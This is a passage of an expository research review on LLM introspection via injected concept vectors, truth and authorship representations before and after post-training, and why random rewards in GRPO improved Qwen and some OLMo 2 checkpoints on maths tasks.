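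In another control, the model read a transcript and judged whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, an injection made it say yes about the other model as often as about itself, although it had no information about the other model. At layers 20 to 35 of Qwen, it said yes about itself clearly more often. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states, but they have since lost confidence in that interpretation. When they asked Qwen about itself with a prompt as long as the transcript, the rate of yes answers was also low. A short prompt about another model raised the rate considerably, though often not to the rate for Qwen itself.

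These controls matter for OLMo because its discrimination score subtracts only the reports made without an injection. Its score of +9.8 points is smaller than the share of yes answers Qwen gave about the cow. The models and injection strengths differ, so this comparison doesn't show that OLMo's result is an artefact, but an injection can produce false answers at that rate. Researchers could ask OLMo's DPO checkpoint the same questions to see how much of the effect remains after accounting for such answers.

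Macar and colleagues found some evidence against a simple bias towards answering yes. Resetting the 200 features that most favour "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection. In 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma reported a thought both when they injected the difference between the two concept vectors and when they injected its opposite. A single direction for agreeing couldn't explain that, since one of the two injections would push the model away from answering yes.

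A different kind of bias is still possible, however. The gates respond to text that precedes "no" in general, so an injection that suppresses them might also make a model more likely to say yes to other questions. The low rates on ordinary questions show that this can't happen everywhere, but it might happen when a prompt has already raised the possibility of a strange inner event, which is also when Qwen gave its false answers. Measuring the gates in Gemma during the cow question would test this.

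Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models detect something unusual, but argue that the models have no access to what it is. When Qwen reported a thought but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong answers should have been related to it.

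When the injection stopped before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injections were at later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, the right word appeared after about 43 words on average and wrong guesses after about 12. So the correct names seem to come largely from continued steering while the model writes.

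This agrees with the Gemma results, where detection worked best with injections in the middle layers and naming worked best with injections in the late layers. Gemma's carriers include features for particular concepts, but the gates combine them into a single answer, so the "yes" need not contain information about the concept.

### Finding the change without post-training

Asking a model to identify the altered sentence, instead of asking a yes-or-no question, gives a different result for when the ability arises. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the model's activations on one of them. They asked which sentence had been altered and took the digit from 1 to 9 that the model scored highest as its answer. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

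The base model, which has had no post-training, was right 89.6% of the time when the vector was injected at the first layer and was four times as long as a typical activation. With the same relative strength at layer 6, accuracy was 37.7%. The team reports that *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) also found that OLMo learns to locate such changes during pretraining.

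Rubin and colleagues say their study doesn't directly test the claim about DPO, because the task is different. A model that has to pick one of nine sentences can compare them with one another, and never has to decide whether anything was injected. The injections also differed in layer and strength.

Even so, the two results together narrow down what DPO might do. Even if base models register an injection, saying yes too readily doesn't fully explain their results, because a model that used the information should still say yes more often when there was an injection, unless it already said yes nearly every time. Gemma's base model said yes on only 42% of normal trials, so the rate could have risen with an injection, but it didn't. Either the information was missing under those conditions, or the base model had it and didn't use it for this question. Researchers could test which is true by giving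 both tasks to the same OLMo checkpoints with the same vectors, layer and strength.

Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Even on the untrained network, the probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. This is possible because attention carries traces of the altered sentence to later positions even before training.

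They argue that a model may need only this easily readable trace to succeed, and that success is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to inspect its own computation. The probe doesn't show that the model uses the same trace when it answers. But if planted concepts leave a similar trace, DPO may have taught OLMo 3.1 to base its yes-or-no answer on an existing signal rather than made it more sensitive to changes in its activations.

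## What models represent and what they answer, before and after post-training

Post-training could change what a model represents or only how it uses that to answer. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this on three weight-only and three fully open models. One task was to judge the truth of statements, a property other researchers had already studied inside Llama models.

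### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The direction is again the difference between two average activations, one for true statements and one for false statements, both read at the full stop.

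In the two larger models, the probes also worked on new topics. A probe fitted on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

A truth probe might only track how likely a sentence is, since true statements are usually more common in text than false ones. Negated statements separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model's most probable country is France, which would make the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets, so the truth probes must use something else.

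Marks and Tegmark also steered the models and scored the effect as

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". D_true and D_false are the averages for true and false statements without steering, and D_steered is the average for false statements after adding the direction. A score of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13B model, the difference between averages scored 0.85, while a direction from logistic regression on the same statements scored 0.33, although both classified about equally well. But a direction for likely text scored 0.70, so the steering result is less specific to truth than the probe result.

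In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false statements was opposite for plain and negated statements, and the two directions lined up only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers track association, such as whether Beijing goes with China, and that later layers compute something closer to truth. They note that their results may not hold outside LLaMA-2.

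Without post-training, the small transformers in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* developed a linear direction that separates true statements from false ones, because the distinction helped them predict the text that followed.

Du then tested whether the direction survives post-training, using the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the Tülu 3 SFT model built on it, and Meta's Instruct model. A probe fitted on the base model classified 95.9% of city statements correctly in the Instruct model, compared with 94.7% for one fitted on the Instruct model itself. Patching activations from the base model into a post-trained one almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the base model's representations of facts and add new ones. However, none of the six datasets in the probe test consisted of negated statements.

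### Measuring sensitivity

Laubrock's main task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The correct answer is known, and the text contains the evidence. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study, so no model can have seen them in training.

The fully open models were OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Like the two OLMo models, and unlike the first Apertus release, Apertus 1.5 has a checkpoint for every stage of post-training. The weight-only models were Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B, which extend the comparison to two more developers.

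For each text, Laubrock subtracted the log probability of "human" from that of "AI" and used the result as the model's score. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of text:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. A general tendency to answer "human" lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change d′ and can't make it negative. A negative d′ means that the model tends to give higher "AI" scores to human texts than to AI texts.

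This measure is useful because the answers themselves barely varied. In 23 of 36 tests, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The results below therefore show small differences in probability, not how often a user would get a wrong answer.

### Post-training and judgments of authorship

Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for news and 3.70 for textbooks. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well on the chats (1.73), so separating the texts doesn't require a sophisticated idea of authorship. The models' own answers were mostly near or below chance.

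The table shows how d′ changed between each base model and its final version, with the same plain prompt for both. The averages are over the three kinds of text.

| Model | Release | Chats | News | Textbooks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | weight-only | −0.51 | −0.82 | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | weight-only | −0.45 | +0.09 | −0.95 | −0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | weight-only | −0.12 | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.45 |
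| OLMo 2 7B | fully open | +0.35 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | fully open | −0.47 | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.36 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | fully open | 0.00 | −0.56 | +0.38 | −0.06 |

The average change was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For a model that starts at chance, this would lower AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. The average fell in every model, but OLMo 2 improved on chats and OLMo 3 improved on textbooks. The OLMo 3 result is unreliable because the model gave little probability to either answer word.

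The drop averages 0.50 in the weight-only models and 0.17 in the fully open ones. This difference may be chance, since each group has only three models and two of the weight-only ones are versions of Gemma 3. Even so, the models with the best-documented training are mostly those with the smallest effect to explain. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the two Gemma models as independent although they share much of their recipe.

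The results also depended on the prompt's wording. The average change across three wordings was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with all three.

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the decline on textbooks came at SFT. OLMo 2 went from −0.12 in the base model to −0.50 after SFT and −0.44 in the final model, and Apertus went from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there. OLMo 3's direction for evaluation awareness also changed most at SFT. There were exceptions for authorship, such as the Instruct version of OLMo 3, which got worse on chats only at DPO.

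Most of the post-trained models seem to have followed an outdated stereotype of AI writing. In chats, they treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI messages came from recent models told to write like friends in a group chat. Qwen3 also did this before post-training, but OLMo 2 did the opposite after SFT. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt helped most models, but each post-trained model tested this way still did worse than its base model.

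Post-training also changed how the models used background information. Laubrock told them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Between these two prompts, an ideal judge would shift the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, while OLMo 3 Think hardly differed from its base model. Part of the increase occurs because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general.

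Nobody else can fully repeat the authorship experiments, because the newspaper texts are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and the students have not agreed to publication. The study is also a new preprint by one author, who used AI coding agents to run the analyses. The exact size of the decline is therefore provisional.

### Locating the change by stitching and patching

Model stitching combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. A base model and its SFT version can exchange layers directly because SFT starts from the base model's weights. If post-training changed only the final steps towards an answer, the stitched model should answer like the checkpoint that supplied its upper layers.

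Patching can also show which part of the prompt matters. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so information about the text reaches the answer through the positions after the text, which contain the question and the cue to answer. Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints either at the text positions or at the positions after them. The table gives the results for Apertus on textbooks, with patches at layer 16 of 32.

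| Version of Apertus | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 |
| SFT | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 |
| SFT, with base activations on the text | −0.11 |
| SFT, with base activations after the text | 0.41 |
| Base, with SFT activations on the text | 0.43 |
| Base, with SFT activations after the text | −0.42 |

The early layers evidently matter, since in OLMo 2 the first six layers of the SFT model were enough to produce the full decline. By the middle of both networks, the difference was in the activations after the text, and swapping the activations on the text itself had almost no effect.

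The stitching results should be read with some caution because several hybrids scored outside the range of the two models that supplied their layers. Adding just the first SFT layer to the Apertus base model raised d′ to 0.73, higher than in either original model. Stitching therefore shows which weights are enough to produce a difference, but not where the model computes it. Stitching and patching also don't provide independent evidence, since patching every position at one layer amounts to stitching at that layer.

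Laubrock repeated the patching at 12 layers. In Apertus below layer 14, activations on the text carried up to about half of the difference, and more in one case, while in OLMo 2 they carried none of it at any layer. So the claim that SFT changed how the model used its representation of the text, but not the representation itself, fits OLMo 2 better than Apertus.

The probe results showed the same pattern in all six models. A probe fitted on the base model's text activations worked almost as well on the final model's. It did much worse in the upper layers at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. Only the chats provide a real test of how well the probe transfers on text activations, because most probes on the other texts were already close to perfect.

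### Negated statements

Laubrock used 748 pairs of negated statements from Marks and Tegmark, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", so that others could repeat the task. Probes on every base model reached the maximum measurable d′ of 4.54, but several base models answered badly. The last column shows the largest share of the post-trained model's improvement that Laubrock reproduced by copying only its activations on the statement into the base model.

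| Model | Base answers | After SFT | Final answers | Share carried by the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 82% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 | 45% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | no improvement |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 | no improvement |

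Post-training greatly improved four of the models, the opposite of its effect on authorship. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already did well before post-training, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse after it. The low scores of the Gemma base models are less certain, because those models assigned only 18% to 32% of their probability to the two answer words.

In the base models, a probe fitted on plain statements gave a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus when applied to negated ones. It evidently responded to whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not", which suggests what went wrong in these models. The early layers of LLaMA-2 show a similar pattern. After SFT, the same kind of probe scored +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus. A direction that works on plain statements therefore does not necessarily represent truth, and Du's evidence that truth directions survive post-training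 may not extend to negation.

SFT led to similar results in OLMo 2 and Apertus but acted mainly at different positions in the prompt. In OLMo 2, it changed the representation of the negated statement. Copying only those activations into the base model at layer 12 produced most of the improvement, even though the base model's own upper layers then computed the answer. The result held when the statement came before the question, so it doesn't depend on the task being given first. In Apertus, most of the improvement appeared at the positions after the statement. Studying only one of these models would therefore have led to a wrong general conclusion about where SFT acts.

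The division is less clear in the Gemma results. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the final model's statement activations into the base model helped little, but copying the base model's activations into the final model removed nearly all of the improvement. The change in these activations was evidently necessary for the improvement but not enough to produce it.

On other tasks, post-training had smaller or less consistent effects. For statements about varied facts, OLMo 2's base answers already scored 1.79, close to its probe's 2.15, and post-training changed the answers' score little. In spotting fake hotel reviews, probes scored between 2.5 and 3.0, but no model's answers scored above 0.86. Post-training lowered the score of Gemma 3 4B's answers from 0.45 to 0.08 and raised that of Qwen3's from 0.06 to 0.50.

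### Adding 2,000 labelled examples

One explanation for the opposite effects is that SFT teaches a model to answer some kinds of questions but not others. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2, which is the Tülu 3 mixture, and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. A sample of about a tenth of the Apertus data gave a similar result. The search used fixed patterns, so it could have missed some requests. It also can't show which examples caused the improvement.

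Laubrock therefore changed the data directly. Each run started from the OLMo 2 base model and trained a small set of added weights on the same 20,000 conversations from the original mixture. Most runs also included 1,994 short judgments of German news texts. The table gives the average d′ over three random seeds.

| Added examples | New news texts from the same source | Newspaper segments | Textbooks | Chats |
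|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| An unrelated question about topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Official SFT model, for comparison | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbooks, while training on random labels or on another question did not. Probes could already separate the texts before this training, so the model didn't need to learn a new representation.

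Training on the same correct labels pushed the chat results below chance, because the features that mark AI news tend to mark human messages in chats. To check this explanation, Laubrock fitted a probe on news in the base model and applied it to the chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the models trained on random labels. The first correlation was still 0.63 after controlling for a classifier based on word frequencies. So the training seems to have trained the model to use a signal it already had in its answers, even on texts where that signal was misleading.

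The experiment shows that a small amount of data can determine how a model uses what it represents, but it doesn't show that such data caused the decline in the official model. The run without added examples stayed close to the base model, whereas official SFT lowered d′ to about −0.5 on newspaper segments and textbooks. Official SFT used about 47 times as many conversations and updated all the weights, so either difference could have contributed to the decline.

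The improvement on negated statements would be easier to trace, because the statements, the SFT data and OLMo 2's base model are all public. Researchers could remove the 2,685 true-or-false requests, repeat the full SFT stage and ask the same questions. If the model still learned to handle negation, it must have learned this from other data, such as mathematics problems that require close reading.

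## Why random rewards improved Qwen and what OLMo checkpoints revealed

In Laubrock's experiment, fine-tuning OLMo 2 on random labels taught it almost nothing about who wrote a text. But in 2025, researchers found that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved a Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems almost as much as correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo 2 mostly failed to improve. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, and OLMo's checkpoints let them test whether a model's response to random rewards depends on how far its training has progressed.

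### How group-relative rewards work

RLVR rewards an answer when a program confirms that it is correct. Most of the studies below use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how their rewards compare. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

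Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantages are therefore 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

With random rewards, a coin flip decides whether each answer is rewarded. If only one of four answers is rewarded and it happens to be wrong, training makes that answer more likely. But it is equally likely that every answer except that one is rewarded, which would reverse all four advantages. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that these effects cancel on average, at least before accounting for details such as clipping and the optimizer.

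A single training run can still change the model a lot. Each update changes the answers the model writes next, so a few random rewards can affect the rest of the run. The starting model and the prompt also matter, because training can only reinforce answers the model writes.

### The original result

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a weight-only model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, rewards for matching an incorrect label by 24.1, and rewards for the right format alone by 13.8.

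Rewards of this kind often produced no gains in Llama 3 or OLMo 2. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that these models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated part of the experiment and found the same contrast. Random rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and eventually lowered its accuracy. They gave only marginal gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so the effect depends on the starting model even within the Qwen family.

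Qwen's gain may be smaller than reported, because its starting score is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official results and standardized tests. *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the work, lists Qwen's reported starting score as 49.4% and the comparison score as 64.3%. If the higher score is right and the final score stays the same, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to about 6.5.

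The prompt could account for some of this gap. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template substantially lowered the accuracy of the Qwen base models, so some of the later improvement may be recovery from an unsuitable format. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues describe a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. Changing the prompt can evidently raise this model's score about as much as training on random rewards.

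### Existing habits and clipping

Shao and colleagues propose that random rewards strengthen habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing code, although it can't run the code and has to work out the result itself. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to more than 90%. If this habit helps Qwen, using it more often would raise accuracy without any information about which answers are correct. Llama and OLMo 2 may lack an equally useful habit.

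This explanation needs something that favours existing habits, because random rewards alone push equally in both directions. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the model. The rule uses the ratio

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the token's probability when the model wrote the answer and π_new is its probability now. For answers with a positive advantage, training stops pushing the token's probability up once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, while one with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Clipping therefore leaves more room for tokens that are already likely.

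In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on how much clipping can alter an update and argue that this effect is too small to teach a model anything. In their experiments, clipping made models more confident in their usual answers, but greater confidence alone did not reliably improve accuracy.

Experiments on OLMo 2 also show that large gains can occur without clipping. In 55 early runs, Mao and colleagues recorded no token whose probability ratio left the permitted range, yet in one of the runs with random rewards the score rose from 16.0% to 85.5%. Shao and colleagues had seen occasional high scores in Qwen without clipping, though clipping might make such gains more frequent in that model.

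Reasoning in code is not necessary for these gains either. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and other spurious rewards improved Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, although Llama almost never wrote code before or after training. The habit explanation could still be right in a broader form, where different models have different useful habits. That version is hard to test unless researchers name the habit before they see which models improve.

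### Starting accuracy

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the starting model's accuracy matters most. If a model answers one problem in four correctly, a typical group of four answers contains three wrong ones, and random rewards reinforce 1.5 of them on average. For a model that answers three in four correctly, those figures fall to one and 0.5. Training should therefore damage the stronger model less, which leaves more room for improvement.

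Chen and colleagues tested models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters and report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families as well as in Qwen-Math. They conclude that the effect does not depend on one model or dataset. This conflicts with the earlier results for Llama, although some of the models they tested were distilled from others. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

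### Memorized test problems

The simplest explanation for the difference between families is that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. MATH-500 is older than Qwen2.5 and easy to find online. Researchers don't have access to Qwen's training data, so they have to look for signs of memorization in the model's behaviour.

When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that only correct rewards produced lasting gains on freshly generated calculation problems. Training with random rewards may have helped Qwen recall answers to familiar problems without helping it solve new ones.

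*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the completion test with more controls. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B showed no sign of memorization, but Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math. This agrees with the original contrast between the families and suggests that the problem extends to a later generation of Qwen.

Over 150 steps of training on incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 fell for the answers but rose for the full text, including the questions. The model got better at producing the answers but worse at predicting ordinary mathematical text. In Llama and OLMo 2, both measures rose.

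### The proposed circuit in Qwen

Yan and colleagues then looked for the part of Qwen that retrieves the memorized answers. They patched activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement this recovered. Patching MLP outputs recovered much more than patching attention heads. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

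They propose that the MLPs in layers 18 to 20 trigger the memorized answer and that the layers from 21 onwards adapt the model's activations to use it. To examine the later layers, they replaced parts of each MLP with uninformative versions and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. For two of the three weight matrices in each MLP, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22. In Llama, it rose steadily with depth instead.

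The best evidence for a causal role comes from an intervention by Yan and colleagues, who raised or lowered Qwen's accuracy on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening selected MLP neurons in these layers. They report that suppressing the neurons removed the gains on those tests without harming general reasoning.

The trigger's location is less certain than described. Patching earlier layers also recovered much of the improvement, so layers 18 to 20 stand out mainly because they come just before the drop. Yan and colleagues also treated every question whose answer changed from wrong to right during training as memorized, though some answers may have changed for other reasons, such as better formatting.

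The comparison with Llama is weak evidence that Llama lacks the circuit. Patching can recover an improvement only if training produced one, and spurious rewards had improved Llama little, if at all. A fairer control would be a model that improved under random rewards on problems it could not have memorized. The researchers had a test of this kind in LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems with no sign of leakage. Qwen improved slightly on it, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that this smaller gain came from formatting or from skills the model already had.

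### Identical answers and rewards for two OLMo 2 checkpoints

To study those existing skills, Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints of the OLMo 2 7B model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. Because the problems were new, the model couldn't have memorized their answers, although it may have seen similar problems.

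Normally, each model learns from its own answers, so a stronger model also has better material to learn from. To remove this difference, the team saved the answers each checkpoint wrote and trained both checkpoints on each set, giving both the same random rewards. The team ran every combination 16 times, with 500 updates per run and no clipping.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
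|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | end of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | early midtraining | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | end of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | early midtraining | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers. The number of wrong answers that received a reward can't explain this, because it was the same for both checkpoints. Chen and colleagues' explanation may still account for why the source of the answers matters, since the midtraining checkpoint improved more from its own answers than from those of the checkpoint at the end of pretraining.

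A few exceptional runs account for much of the difference. On answers from the end of pretraining, the midtraining checkpoint gained less than the other checkpoint in 9 of the 16 pairs, but one of its runs reached 80%. Only one of the team's six planned statistical tests remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. It showed that, on those answers, the midtraining checkpoint changed by an average of 13.6 points in either direction, compared with 1.8 for the other checkpoint. The evidence that midtraining makes a model more sensitive to random rewards is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes improvement more likely.

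The scoring program could also pick up the wrong number, because the model sometimes answered a question and then invented and answered another. When the team ignored everything after a new question began, the starting scores reversed, with the pretraining checkpoint at 41.5% and the midtraining checkpoint at 14.5%. Training lowered the pretraining checkpoint's score to between 21% and 29% on average and raised the midtraining checkpoint's to between 38% and 39%.

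The two checkpoints still respond differently, but the pretraining checkpoint no longer seems unable to do the problems. On this measure, random rewards raised the midtraining checkpoint to about the level where the pretraining checkpoint started. Part of the gain may come from recovering an ability that midtraining had temporarily made harder to express.

### Three phases of response to training

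Mao and colleagues also trained 37 OLMo 2 checkpoints in the usual way, with each model learning from its own answers. They describe three phases. A "dormant" model learns little even from correct rewards, a "receptive" one learns from correct rewards but hardly from random ones, and an "autodidactic" one can improve a lot with either. The table shows results for five checkpoints, with four runs on correct rewards and eight on random ones.

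| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best run, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into midtraining | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5% |
| 13 billion tokens into midtraining | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 | 20.0% |
| 50 billion tokens into midtraining | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

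The pretraining checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both started with a score of 3.5%. With correct rewards, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached only 8.5%, while the best run from the later one reached 55%. The later checkpoint had evidently acquired something useful that its starting score did not reflect.

The second transition shows up much more in the best runs than in the average. With random rewards, none of the 200 runs started from pretraining checkpoints finished at 50% or higher, while 15 of the 96 started from midtraining checkpoints did. But the mean gain was above ten points at only three of the 12 midtraining checkpoints and was negative at four. Averaged over all 96 runs, the gain was about 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points at the end of pretraining.

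High scores were also unstable. Of the midtraining runs, 35 reached 50% at some scheduled test, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. In a separate experiment, the team used correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones afterwards. One run had reached 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 3.0%.

All 15 successful runs scored below 50% when the team required the answer on a separate line with the specified marker, and 11 scored zero, so they had not simply learned to follow the requested format. The models were giving the right number in another form, such as an ordinary sentence. Some of the improvement may come from finishing answers more clearly, which would help the scoring program even if the model's arithmetic stayed the same.

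The phases came in a similar order on other tasks but at different times, so a checkpoint can be receptive on one task and dormant on another. At 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards raised accuracy on questions about invented people and cities to 97.5%, when arithmetic had barely improved. On Python programming problems, random rewards never raised a pretraining checkpoint above 1.5%, but the best midtraining run reached 19%.

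### Training on meaningless questions

If random rewards work by strengthening an ability the model already has, the questions used in training may not matter much. Mao and colleagues tested this at the last midtraining checkpoint by changing the training questions and keeping the same arithmetic test. Every prompt, except in the last row of the table, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning.

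| Training questions | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best run | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens without the instruction | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

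The model started at about 20.5%, so the average fell in most conditions. Some runs on random tokens still improved greatly, although random tokens contain no problem to solve and no answer to recall. This is strong evidence that memorized answers aren't necessary for a large gain. Without the instruction, the model hardly changed. The instruction seems to make the model write something like a mathematical solution, and random rewards can then strengthen or weaken that behaviour.

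The team repeated both random-token conditions on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with eight runs each.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Mean with the instruction | Best with the instruction | Mean without it | Best without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, end of midtraining | 20.5% | 17.5% | 68.5% | 20.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3% | 50.8% | 91.5% | 46.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 16.6% | 64.0% | 19.6% | 31.5% |

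With the instruction, all three models had at least one run that improved by more than 35 points. But four of Qwen's eight runs gained more than ten points, compared with one of Llama's eight and four of OLMo 2's 32. On average, Qwen improved while the other two got worse. Shao and colleagues first reported this pattern, and here it appears on a test where memorized answers can't explain it. With only eight runs each for Qwen and Llama, the difference in averages could be due to chance.

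### Why the first OLMo test found nothing

The two OLMo 2 results may both be right, even though they look contradictory. One difference is that MATH-500 contains competition problems, while Mao and colleagues used short arithmetic questions on which training with correct rewards brought midtraining checkpoints to nearly 100% accuracy. OLMo 2 probably had more unused ability on the easier task, so random rewards could raise its accuracy more.

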